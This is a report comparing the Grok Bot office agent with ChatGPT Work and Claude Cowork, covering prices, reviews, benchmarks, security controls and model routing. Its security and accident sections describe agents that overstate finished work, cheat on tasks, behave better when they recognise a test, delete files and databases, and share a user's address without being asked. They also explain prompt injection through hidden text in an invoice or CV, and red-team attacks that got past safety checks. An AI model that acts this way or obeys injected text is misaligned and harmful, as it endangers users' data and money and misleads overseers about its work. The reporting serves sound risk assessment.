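The first complaints about Grok Bot concerned who could use it. Under Cursor's launch announcement, customers on the cheaper Pro plan asked why SpaceXAI had left them out, and one threatened to cancel. A SuperGrok Heavy subscriber, whose plan was supposed to include Grok Bot, reported being asked to pay another $250 a month. Kharisma thought this was probably a launch-day fault. SpaceXAI addressed the Pro customers' complaint on 26 August.

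Usage was a more lasting problem. One early tester, who liked Grok Bot, had used more tokens in a month than in the previous five years. Another customer bought Cursor Ultra to try it and found that the app showed 48% of the allowance gone while the Cursor dashboard showed no usage. These are individual reports from the first days of a beta, but a customer paying by the token needs the two figures to agree.

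Anthropic had faced similar anger in July 2025, when Claude Code users complained that it had tightened their limits without telling them. Such complaints are weak evidence of which company was the most generous, since the heaviest users reach the limits first and are the most likely to write about them.

### The new subscription in October

On 12 October, SpaceXAI replaced these plans for new customers with The X Subscription, which combined Grok, Cursor and the social network X. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists an $8 plan without Grok Bot and three plans that include it, at $30, $100 and $200 a month. The lowest monthly price of Grok Bot for a new customer thus rose from $20 to $30. Team seats cost the same as individual plans, so a new team of ten could get Grok Bot from $300 a month, $100 less than with Cursor's old Standard seats.

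New customers also lost the separate allowance. Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps now shared one weekly pool, much as OpenAI's agents did, so a programmer's coding could leave no usage for the Bots. The $200 plan had 12.5 times the usage of the $30 plan for less than seven times the price, which favoured people who used several Bots heavily. Existing Cursor customers could stay on their old plans.

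The new plans made it easier to avoid a surprise bill. Customers paid for extra usage with credit bought in advance, and could set a monthly limit on that usage. By 12 November, SpaceXAI was also telling customers on the older plans how to cap their extra charges, though a Bot in the middle of a job could go slightly over the cap.

SpaceXAI also told customers they would pay the same per token when Grok Bot gave a task to Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In Cursor's code editor, subscribers to the new plans paid extra for Anthropic's models from the first request.

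## Which product did the work best when tested?

Grok Bot did best in what seems to be the only published test comparing it directly with ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. In September 2026, the website RuntimeWire gave the same nine tasks to five assistants. Grok Bot passed seven, while ChatGPT Work and Cowork passed four each. The test was small, and RuntimeWire judged none of the five fit to run overnight without supervision. Reviewers who used Grok Bot for days or weeks mostly liked it, but they wrote more about its convenience than its accuracy.

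### The evidence SpaceXAI offered at launch

The staff testimonials at launch included no figures for how often a Bot finished a job or made a mistake. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether it is safe to skip checking the work, as Bennett did when claiming to be "2-3x more efficient". If a job that once took an hour now takes 20 to 30 minutes, adding a 15-minute check would reduce the gain to between 1.3 and 1.7 times.

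Emma in operations gave SpaceXAI a similar account. Emma checked the Bots every 15 minutes at first, but later left them alone because they had "gotten better with time". The Bots may have improved, but Emma may also have just got used to them. SpaceXAI gave no error counts for the first and later weeks, which would have helped to settle the question.

Roman, who works on Grok Bot, said that most AI gets a job 90% done, while Grok Bot can finish it because it puts the work in the program where a person would have put it. That claim can be tested, but work in the right program can still be incorrect. For example, an invoice can be in the right accounting system with the wrong amount on it.

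### RuntimeWire's nine tasks

RuntimeWire published its results on 16 September, five weeks after the launch. The nine tasks included work on an email inbox and tests of whether the assistants behaved safely. An OpenAI model graded each assistant pass or fail on each task and gave it an overall score.

| Product | Tasks passed, out of nine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | 7 | 4.00 |
| Claude Cowork | 4 | 3.12 |
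| ChatGPT Work | 4 | 2.96 |

Cowork and ChatGPT Work were close together on both measures, and Grok Bot was well ahead of them.

In the inbox task, four of the five assistants read a real mailbox instead of the one RuntimeWire had supplied, and failed. In an office this would be a serious mistake, because the user would get a confident summary of the wrong messages. But the test's set-up was probably partly to blame, since four products made the same mistake. An assistant connected to someone's email would normally be right to look there when asked about the inbox.

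Without the inbox task, Grok Bot would still win, leading both rivals by at least two tasks. At most one product can have passed that task. If it was Grok Bot, its total falls to six out of eight, and the two rivals stay at four. If Grok Bot was among the four that failed, it keeps all seven passes.

A bigger weakness is that each assistant had only one session. Grok Bot and Cowork passed 11 tasks between them. If they were equally good, Grok Bot would still get seven or more of those passes about one time in six by luck. Pooling the results of Cowork and ChatGPT Work lowers the chance to about one in nine. These figures are rough because they treat the tasks as equally hard, but they suggest Grok Bot's lead could be luck.

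Agents' results vary from one attempt to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested AI models on office tasks and measured how consistently four of them failed. Between 29% and 54% of each model's lost points came from items it got wrong on every attempt. The rest came from items it got right at least once, so a second session with the same assistants could have given noticeably different totals.

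ChatGPT Work scored lowest of the three even though the judge was an OpenAI model, so any bias toward work resembling its own did not decide the order. RuntimeWire also left three scoring dimensions out of its results, so the 4.00 describes only part of Grok Bot's performance.

RuntimeWire relied partly on the assistants' own reports of what they had done, which is harder to excuse. In Artificial Analysis' study, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limit. An assistant that overstates its success would gain from a test that relies on its own report, and nobody knows whether the five assistants overstated their success equally.

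RuntimeWire's result is still the best evidence on how the three products compared that September. Based on that result, Grok Bot is the most likely winner on jobs like these, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

The judgment about overnight work is easier to accept, because even Grok Bot, the winner, failed two of the nine tasks. If three Bots handled a job in turn, each succeeding at the same rate, and nobody caught their errors, the whole job would come out right about 47% of the time (7/9 × 7/9 × 7/9). A Bot that checks the others' work could improve on that, but a customer would need to know how often it catches mistakes.

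The products have also changed since, so RuntimeWire's ranking may no longer hold in December. In November, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) promised better documents and presentations and more reliable browsing. OpenAI and Anthropic also updated their agents that autumn.

### What reviewers found over days and weeks

Longer use can reveal problems that a single session misses. The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer complained about Grok Bot's model router after weeks of early use. McAteer, who spent five days with Grok Bot for Latent Space, had a similar complaint and would sometimes have liked to save the strongest model for hard jobs and use a smaller, faster one for the rest.

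McAteer used Grok Bot every day, but not as the main agent at work or at home. It was useful for administration, summaries, news searches and project management, which McAteer called "shallow work". Grok Bot hides the technical details, which did not help with programming that required close attention to the code. McAteer doubted that it would soon write most of an engineer's code changes.

Unrelated jobs also accumulate in a Bot's single conversation, and as the conversation grew, McAteer found it harder to tell which instructions still applied to the current job. McAteer was happy to delegate as long as the results were easy to check, but Bennett had stopped requiring that.

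Claire Vo, who hosts the podcast *How I AI*, was more enthusiastic. In *My Hands-On Review of GrokBot, Cursor Origin, and the Grok 4.6 Model* (2026), she reported on Grok Bot a week after its launch. She set up five Bots and used them for a week, according to *I tested Grok Bot, Grok 4.6, and Cursor Origin* in Lenny's Newsletter.

Grok Bot won Vo over by letting her connect several accounts from the same service. She runs several businesses and has at least six email addresses. Lenny's Newsletter's *Grok Bot + Grok 4.6* described managing multiple accounts as a problem that other agent platforms seemed to ignore. McAteer also liked the feature because it put a work calendar and a personal calendar in one view.

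Vo's review on ChatPRD also covers routines, such as an hourly sweep of her inbox. She had to be more explicit when setting them up than with OpenClaw, but found them "rock-solid" afterwards. This is one of the few comments on reliability from anyone outside SpaceXAI. However, it is based on her first week of use, and a routine that runs on time can still misfile an email.

By September, Vo had moved everything she did with OpenClaw to Grok Bot. Lenny's Newsletter's *Grok Bot vs. OpenClaw* lists Bots that manage six inboxes, coordinate her family, review code changes, support customers and shop for clothes. Her decision is stronger evidence than a first impression, because moving a working system takes effort and she had used both products. But she was replacing OpenClaw, so her choice is weak evidence of whether Grok Bot was better than Cowork or ChatGPT Work.

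Mostly Serious' *Early impressions of Grok Bot*, an August account, compares Grok Bot with OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents. The reviewer, who works at an agency, describes giving almost every job to a chief of staff Bot. The reviewer often had to tell the main agent in Codex and Claude Code to use helpers, but wrote that Grok Bot "just knows when to hand work off". The reviewer also thought that agents made fewer mistakes when they reviewed each other's work, but did not count the mistakes.

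Some early users also had help that later customers would not get. Lenny's Newsletter reported that the Grok Bot team personally onboarded nearly 300 of its first users. People taught by a product's builders will avoid many of the usual errors and may be inclined to praise it. None of the reviewers named here is known to have been in that group.

### Grok Bot against two Chinese agents

Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, ran a more demanding test and described it in much more detail in *实测 Grok Bot* (2026), published on 3 November. For the article, 吴海明 (Wu Haiming) gave the same research job to Grok Bot and two Chinese products, WorkBuddy and Qoder CN. Each had to form a team of agents and write a Chinese-language review of research on model routers.

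吴海明 chose the topic because it is easy to get wrong. Different papers use similar names for different methods, and a project's paper and website may give different figures. The review had to include 3,000 to 4,000 Chinese characters of text, a table of at least 12 original papers, a section on open questions and a source for every important number. An agent that had not written the review had to check it, and the team had to record who found each error and how it was corrected.

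| Product | Time taken | What Leiphone thought it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | 12 min 49 s | Speed, and the widest range of papers |
| Qoder CN | 14 min 42 s | Agents correcting each other's errors |
| WorkBuddy | 21 min 43 s | The text closest to a draft an editor could use |

Grok Bot's main agent divided the work among researcher, project manager and writer Bots. The researcher compared 19 papers and distinguished studies with confusingly similar names, and the project manager checked the numbers. The researcher then found two percentages in the finished draft that the team had not confirmed, and the writer removed them. Another handoff corrected the reference numbers of two papers. Leiphone matched these changes to the files and conversations, which is good evidence that the Bots checked each other's work on this job.

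Qoder CN's team found that one agent could not find the source of a claim that a router called RouteLLM cut costs by up to 85%. A second agent traced the claim to the project's own website. A table in the paper gave a cost-saving ratio of 3.66, which means saving about 73%. The two figures came from different test conditions, so the review had to explain each separately rather than treat them as the same result.

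Each of the three finished reviews still had faults in its references, figures or classification of methods. 吴海明 concluded that these products now needed to compete on reliability, meaning whether a correction is carried through every handoff into the final document. That is a sensible standard for Grok Bot too, because it produced eight separate files for one review and a correction could be lost between them.

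Grok Bot finished nine minutes faster than WorkBuddy, but a person may need longer than that to edit its text to WorkBuddy's standard. 吴海明 did not measure the editing time. The test covered only one job and included no product from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it cannot support or contradict RuntimeWire's ranking.

### Test scores of the models behind the products

There are many more tests of AI models than of the office agents built on them. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 the day after Grok Bot's launch, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) found the model especially strong at agent work. On a private test of long office projects, Grok 4.6 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but worse than the Claude Opus 5 family. It took about 53 turns per task, compared with 103 for Opus 5, and read about a quarter as much text.

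As of August, Grok 4.6 had the second-highest score on a banking test for agents, at 50.7%, behind the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Both models failed nearly half of the test.

A company can make its model look better by choosing which scores to show. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) charts Grok 4.6 just behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The chart leaves out Opus 5, which led the index with 63 points to Grok 4.6's 61.

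A week later, Musk shared a post showing Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 tied at 59 on a different index, which measures agent work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) called this the benchmark business buyers now use to choose an agent supplier, but gave no evidence.

A benchmark's name can mislead when its versions differ in difficulty. Owen (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line*, explained that the model scored 88% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 26% on version 3.0, which is much harder. On version 3.0, Opus 5 scored 43.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.6%.

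SpaceXAI had run Grok 4.6 below its highest reasoning setting, while the rivals ran at their highest, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to Grok. But the setting may not explain much of the gap. On Cursor's own coding test, the higher setting raised Grok 4.6's score only from 69.9% to 70.8%.

These scores don't settle which product works best, because they also depend on the software around the model, which controls what screen information the model receives, which tools it can use and when it must stop. In an extreme example, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with OpenAI's own software and 62.7% with the test's standard software.

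RuntimeWire's results suggest the same. Grok Bot beat Anthropic's Cowork, even though Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 on Artificial Analysis' office projects. Either the software around the models made up the difference, or the products were using other models, or Grok Bot won by chance. Customers could not rule out that Grok Bot was using another model, because its router chose the model for them.

By December, the best models made few mistakes on simple office work in a browser. Artificial Analysis tested them on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models could use only screenshots, clicks and typing, and a program checked the files they saved, so their claims about the work could not raise their scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Most of the lost points came from misreading the screen, and Terra and Opus lost none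 through errors in clicking, typing or saving.

These results are much newer than the August products, and they leave out much of what makes an agent's job difficult. Every task took place in Microsoft's web programs, with the files already supplied, so a model that reads spreadsheets perfectly could still get stuck at a supplier's login page.

The way a product uses its model also affects the cost. When Artificial Analysis repeated the tasks with tools for running code instead of a browser, the top models scored two to three points higher. With Opus 5.5, an attempt cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. Two products could therefore use the same model and do the same job about equally well, but one could cost three times as much to run.

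## Could a business trust these agents with its accounts?

In autumn 2026, a business could reasonably let any of these agents read its mail and prepare drafts, but had good reason to require a person's approval for payments and deletions. No company had found a complete defence against prompt injection, so a customer's safety depended heavily on what it let the agent access. Grok Bot launched with fewer published controls for companies than ChatGPT Work. SpaceXAI added many of the missing controls on 3 September, mostly for customers on Enterprise plans.

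### How an attacker can use an agent's access

If a small firm uses an employee's account to sign an agent in to its email, customer database and payment service, the agent can do whatever that account allows, including forwarding the customer list or paying a new supplier. The payment service can check whose account is signed in, but not whether a request began with the employee or with something the agent read.

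An AI model receives its user's request and the contents of an email in the same form, as text, and prompt injection exploits this. An attacker might hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. If the model treats the sentence as part of its job, it sends the list from the employee's own account, and the attacker doesn't need a password. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that such agents blur the line between data and code, and between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat.

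Such an attack may work without the user doing anything. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without a click from the victim.

An agent can also reveal private information when nobody is attacking it. In late September, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!"

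An approval step before Muse shared the address would have helped Robb, but a filter for hostile instructions would not have, because the buyer had asked an ordinary question. Veronica Rivera, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" and said its usefulness and risk both depend on which keys the user hands over.

### Why shared logins make a mistake worse

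All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, so an attacker who misleads one Bot may be able to use every login on that computer. Suppose an employee has five Bots, and each needs three accounts that the others don't. If the Bots had separate computers, an attacker who misled the recruiting Bot with hidden text in a job applicant's CV could reach three accounts. On the shared computer, the attacker could reach all 15, including the bank session the employee opened for the expenses Bot.

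Sharing also gives the attacker more ways in. The recruiting Bot reads CVs, the expenses Bot reads invoices and the support Bot reads messages from strangers, and all of them can use the same logins.

In November, SpaceXAI told customers, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." The problem also affects colleagues who share a Team Bot, because the apps and secrets its owner adds work in every teammate's chat with it. SpaceXAI therefore advises owners to add only what they are happy for all those teammates to use.

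A single agent with many logins has much the same weakness. ChatGPT Work can reuse a login in later tasks, and Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, where the user is probably signed in to several services. But OpenAI and Anthropic didn't present those products as a team of separate workers, so Grok Bot's customers have more reason to assume, wrongly, that the recruiting Bot can't open the bank account.

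### What SpaceXAI had not documented at launch

The day after Grok Bot launched, eWEEK listed what a company's security staff would still need to know. SpaceXAI had not explained how Grok Bot handled the credentials customers gave it, whether it logged a Bot's actions, which actions needed approval, how to undo an error, or how it stored and deleted saved routines and long-term memory.

SpaceXAI's general terms for business customers let it keep data for up to 30 days after a session ended, with some exceptions. eWEEK could not establish whether that limit applied to Grok Bot. The limit would have been a poor fit for the product, since a Bot has to keep data about a monthly routine for longer than a month.

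eWEEK's criticism was slightly too broad. Tech Dev Notes recorded that the documentation SpaceXAI published on launch day included a page on approvals, security and privacy and another on teams and enterprises. Companies therefore had some guidance. But they had to wait three weeks for a page written for security reviewers, which Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) dates to 3 September. Instructions for managing identities and connecting Bots to private networks had appeared the evening before, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026).

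### What the enterprise release closed, and what it left

On 3 September, SpaceXAI announced "access, network, and audit controls" for large companies. It also said thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot since launch, so they had started without those controls.

The table sets eWEEK's questions against what SpaceXAI had documented by late October.

| Question | SpaceXAI's answer | What remained |
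|---|---|---|
| Where do credentials stay? | Connector tokens stay on Cursor's servers, website sessions on the user's cloud computer | All of the user's Bots can use them |
| Is there a record of what Bots did? | Audit logs, plus an optional 90-day record of Bot actions | Enterprise only; the record of actions is off by default |
| Which actions need approval? | Auto Review, the AI model that checks actions, decides; administrators can enforce it and add rules | Enforcement is Enterprise only, and the check depends on a model's judgment |
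| Can a company undo an error? | Administrators can stop an employee's cloud computer | No way for customers to restore it to an earlier point |
| How long does data last? | Files and sessions stay until someone removes them; Cursor deletes or returns data within 30 days of a written instruction after the service ends | A company cannot set its own retention period |

Audit logs cover events such as creating a Bot or changing who has access. To find out which commands a Bot ran before it damaged a customer record, a company needs the separate record of actions, which an administrator must have switched on beforehand.

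Enterprise administrators can also limit Bots' computers to a list of approved websites. This makes it harder for injected text to trick a Bot into sending data to an attacker's server, but it can't stop every leak, because a Bot that is allowed to send email can still send a file to the wrong person. If an administrator sets no policy, Bots can reach any site. Blocking a connector doesn't block the same service's website, so an administrator who wants to keep Bots out of a service has to block both.

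By 12 November, administrators could instead block up to 50 named sites and leave the rest open. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* describes this blocking as best effort and warns against treating it as a security boundary.

Smaller firms, such as a ten-person company on Cursor's $40 team seats, had Bots that could send messages and change records just as an Enterprise customer's could. But these firms had no audit log or list of approved sites, and they couldn't make their staff keep Auto Review on. By late November, according to SpaceXAI, a Bot ran its actions without checking them first if the user had turned Auto Review off.

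In the app's chats, a Bot can see the number and security code of a payment card saved in Vault, Grok Bot's password store, and can pay at a checkout without asking for approval each time. Customers who want to approve every payment have to keep the card out of Vault. SpaceXAI is stricter about email. If a routine or an incoming message leads a Bot to write from its own address, the email waits as a draft until the user presses Send.

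Grok Bot's computers run only in the United States, and customers cannot host them on their own premises, so a firm that must keep its data in another country cannot use it. SpaceXAI can point to two international certificates that cover Grok Bot, one for managing information security and one for managing AI, both held by Cursor's maker, Anysphere. These certify how the company runs its security and AI programmes, but they do not show that a Bot will resist a hostile email.

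### The Grok Build uploads

SpaceXAI damaged its reputation with security staff a month before Grok Bot launched. In July, an independent researcher known as Cerblab found that Grok Build, the company's coding agent, was uploading entire code repositories to SpaceXAI's cloud storage. A repository holds a program's source code and usually the full history of changes to it.

A coding agent normally sends its model the parts of the code it reads. In one of Cerblab's tests, Grok Build uploaded the whole repository even though the prompt told it to reply "OK" and read no files. Cerblab recovered from that upload a marked file that the agent had been told not to open. In another test, on 12 GB of random files, Grok Build sent 5.10 GiB to storage before the upload broke off, but exchanged only 192 KB with the model.

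The agent also sent a file of unredacted passwords and access keys. Switching off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. Cerblab added that this did not prove SpaceXAI trained its models on the code.

Gergely reports in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that SpaceXAI then turned the uploads off remotely, though the code for them remained in the program. The company next said that it had stopped keeping users' coding data by default as of 12 July and was deleting what it already held. On 15 July, after Sam Altman had commented publicly, SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source code. The company said that business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement had not been affected.

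Musk wrote that keeping some data helped with debugging and that "your privacy settings are always respected". Debugging might explain a record of the agent's session, but it is a poor explanation for uploading years of code history and files the agent never opened.

Grok Build is a different product from Grok Bot, so its uploads don't show that Grok Bot mishandles data. Gergely points out that Cursor, which runs Grok Bot's computers, had designed its code search to store none of the customer's code on its servers. But SpaceXAI did release an agent that collected far more than users had reason to expect, and an outsider had to discover it. Because the code has been published, others can check what Grok Build sends now, but customers have to take the company's word for the deletion.

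### What OpenAI and Anthropic offered companies

OpenAI had answered more of eWEEK's questions before Grok Bot existed. Administrators on its Enterprise and Edu plans could decide who used ChatGPT Work, which company information and tools it could reach, and what actions it could take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. On the web, they could also control its browser and network access.

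OpenAI's Compliance API let companies see conversations and actions. OpenAI said the API had been part of a logging service since December 2025, and that the service exported records as files nobody could alter. Administrators could see each workspace agent's configuration, changes and runs, and could suspend an agent that misbehaved. According to OpenAI, users could require a workspace agent to ask before editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event.

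A small firm was again worse off, because OpenAI announced the central controls for its Enterprise and Edu plans but not for its Business plan. Suspending an agent only prevents further damage. If the agent has already overwritten a budget, the company still needs a backup to restore it.

In Cowork, administrators controlled whether Claude could send email or change files through Microsoft 365, and users could make Claude ask before using a connector. Claude Managed Agents offered a full log and stronger protection for credentials, but only to companies that built their own software on it.

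Cowork needed the user's computer for browser work, which also limited the damage it could do. If the laptop was closed overnight, a misled Claude could still misuse a connector, but it could not open the bank's website.

### How well did the defences against prompt injection work?

SpaceXAI and OpenAI both have a second AI model check important actions before the agent carries them out. This is useful because the agent may already have accepted an attacker's instruction. In November, Grok Bot's Auto Review considered the user's request and did not count text from an email or web page as a request. It should therefore stop a Bot that was asked to file invoices from forwarding the customer list. A payment to the wrong account is harder to catch when the user has asked the agent to pay suppliers, because it looks like the intended payment.

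OpenAI reported that its version blocked 100% of its testers' attempts to extract protected data, including kinds of attack that were absent from the reviewing model's training. This is a strong result for one kind of harm, but it doesn't measure how often the same check would stop an unwanted payment or deletion.

The underlying models are less secure. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on resisting injected instructions in outside content. If that means about one attack in 35 succeeded, an attacker who sent 24 such messages would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, assuming independent attempts. OpenAI's two figures are compatible because the second model can block an action after the first has followed an injected instruction.

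A perfect score on a security test can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode that replaces many permission requests with a safety check, and it became the default in mid-August. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and all 720 attempts failed. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

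Both results can be correct, because the hired firm measured resistance to the attacks it had chosen, and Rehberger looked for one the firm had missed. Both results are for Claude Code, not Cowork, which has different tools and permissions. Like the firm's result, OpenAI's 100% covers only the attacks that OpenAI tried.

Contests with many attackers are a harder test. In March, the AI security company Gray Swan published the results of a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models with injected instructions. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported that "no model came out clean". In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, in realistic office jobs such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor is an AI security company, so it has a commercial interest in showing the danger,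 but its finding agrees with Gray Swan's.

SpaceXAI gives no success rate in its security documentation and acknowledges that its protections "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk. Besides Auto Review, it relies on more dependable measures that still work when a model is fooled, such as keeping users' computers separate and, for Enterprise customers only, a list of approved websites. By November, SpaceXAI was also testing a feature that lets an Enterprise customer's own security software inspect each request before it reaches the AI model.

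### Accidents on record

In April, an agent's error caused 30 hours of chaos at PocketOS, a software company that works mainly with car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, remained "bullish" on the technology, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026).

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, has two entries about GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family that ChatGPT Work used at launch. In one, an agent reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory on a Mac. In the other, the model reportedly deleted a software engineer's production database during local testing. In another entry, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list.

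The titles of these entries name the models but don't mention ChatGPT Work or Cowork. The entries show the kind of damage to plan for, but they can't be used to rank the three companies, because a widely used model will appear more often and many accidents go unreported.

Keeping an agent off the user's machine would prevent some of it. Grok Bot has an advantage because it works mainly on its cloud computer and by default asks before running a command on the user's laptop. SpaceXAI recommends setting that permission to "Never allow" unless a Bot has a specific reason to work on local files. The rivals' desktop apps can work directly with local files, which is useful for some jobs but puts more files at risk of deletion.

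### How often the underlying models cheat

An agent can also cheat, for instance by taking a shortcut that makes an unfinished task look complete. In December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compared how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok.

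*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent in the test that was asked to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent might delete the one entry that stops the accounts from balancing.

Gray Swan tested models, not Grok Bot, ChatGPT Work or Cowork. A product can block a deletion or ask the user first. Grok Bot's router may also send a job to Opus 5.5 instead of a Grok model, so the 50.9% may not be Grok Bot's rate. The result is still a good reason for Grok Bot's customers to check finished work, because they cannot choose the model and an approval step may not catch a figure that the model changed without telling them.

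Fable 5.2 may cheat more often in an office than its 4.1% suggests if it recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. A higher rate for Fable would narrow Claude's lead over Grok 4.7, but test recognition could not explain why Grok cheated so often.

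### Users who deleted their agents

On 6 October, Business Insider reported that some early users of personal agents had deleted them over privacy worries (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). The agents on the market by then included Meta's Muse and Instinct, an assistant that can read a user's email, messages and calendar and use audio, location and screen data. SC Media reported that Instinct's testers praised its abilities but objected to its terms of service.

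Deleting an agent may not delete what it has collected. In one AI Incident Database entry, Instinct reportedly summarised a founder's emails after the founder had disconnected it from Google, because it had kept copies. Deleting a Grok Bot is not enough to end its access. The customer has to stop its routines, sign out of websites, revoke each connector at the service itself and remove any sensitive files.

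One person Business Insider interviewed still used Grok Bot but had not connected it to his email. He went without the inbox work that several reviewers liked most, but a stranger could not reach his Bot just by emailing him.

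## Is Grok Bot still a rival if it runs on Anthropic's model?

Grok Bot still competes with Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work for office customers, but it now does some of its work with Anthropic's model. Elon Musk announced on 7 October 2026 that it would use Claude Opus 5.5 and other outside models, and by 12 November SpaceXAI was describing it as already using them. Anthropic, in turn, rents computing capacity from SpaceX for billions of dollars a month.

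### Musk's post and what followed

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would use "the best back end model for any given task", naming Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Constantin pointed out that Musk had not said which tasks would go to which outside model. Musk also did not say in the post who would pay for those models or what customer data their makers would receive.

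*Grok Bot and Claude*, published three days later by the machine-written news site The Stochastic Parrot (2026), describes a follow-up in which Musk distinguished simple questions from complex ones without naming a company for either. The site found no entry for the change in Grok Bot's changelog, although an undated Cursor help article already described the routing as current practice.

On 8 October, the Korean reporter 송 cited an employee as saying that every Bot ran on Opus 5.5, which went further than Musk's post (*머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*, 2026). By 12 November, SpaceXAI was telling customers that Grok Bot chose between the company's own models and outside ones for each task, so the employee's claim was either too broad or true only for a while. SpaceXAI named Opus 5.5 in that answer but not Midjourney or Suno, so the answer confirms only part of Musk's announcement.

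Constantin wrote that Grok Bot would "no longer run only on" SpaceX's own models, but SpaceXAI had not disclosed at launch which models it used. Customers could already ask for other models, at least for programming. By August, HarryMunro had asked on Cursor's forum, in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, about the coding agents that Grok Bot starts. According to the reply, users could tell Grok Bot which model these agents should use, and the work would count against their ordinary Cursor allowance.

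### Who pays for Claude, and what Anthropic receives

SpaceXAI charges customers the same per token whether the router sends a job to Opus 5.5 or a Grok model, so it may have to cover any difference in cost. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written in July, compared with $2 and $6 for Grok 4.5. A job that reads 5 million tokens and writes 100,000 would have cost $27.50 with Opus 4.8 and $10.60 with Grok 4.5. The gap may have been smaller by October, because Opus 5.5 was cheaper and SpaceXAI may have negotiated a discount.

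Customers could still pay more for a job that goes to Claude. On Artificial Analysis' long office projects in August, Opus 5 took more turns than Grok 4.6 and read far more text. If Opus 5.5 works similarly, a job sent to it would use up a weekly allowance much faster, even at the same price per token.

This pricing also gives SpaceXAI a reason to choose Grok when Claude would do the job slightly better, because it doesn't have to pay a supplier for Grok. SpaceXAI would lose customers if the results were poor, which limits this incentive, but customers can't check the router's choices.

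Claude has to receive the material for its part of a job, which can include the user's message, web pages and results from connected apps. 송 reported in October that SpaceXAI had not published the terms for handling this data. By late November, SpaceXAI had documented that outside model providers did not keep prompts or outputs if the customer had Cursor's Privacy Mode on. The providers could still run safety checks and store flagged material for investigation.

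A company using Grok Bot cannot keep its data away from a particular provider. It can restrict which models its staff use in Cursor's code editor, but SpaceXAI does not apply those restrictions to Grok Bot. If a law firm's client forbids sending documents to Anthropic, for example, the firm can't enforce that with a setting in Grok Bot. SpaceXAI tells customers whose contracts limit outside data processors to contact their account team. Only companies on Cursor's list of processors may receive the data, so customers can also check that list for Midjourney and Suno.

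### Competing on the model or on the product

When a Bot enters an invoice on a supplier's website, the AI model reads the screenshot and decides where to click. The product provides the computer, the saved login, the schedule, the Bot's memory of earlier invoices and the approval step before the Bot submits anything. SpaceXAI can change the model without making the customer set up the rest again.

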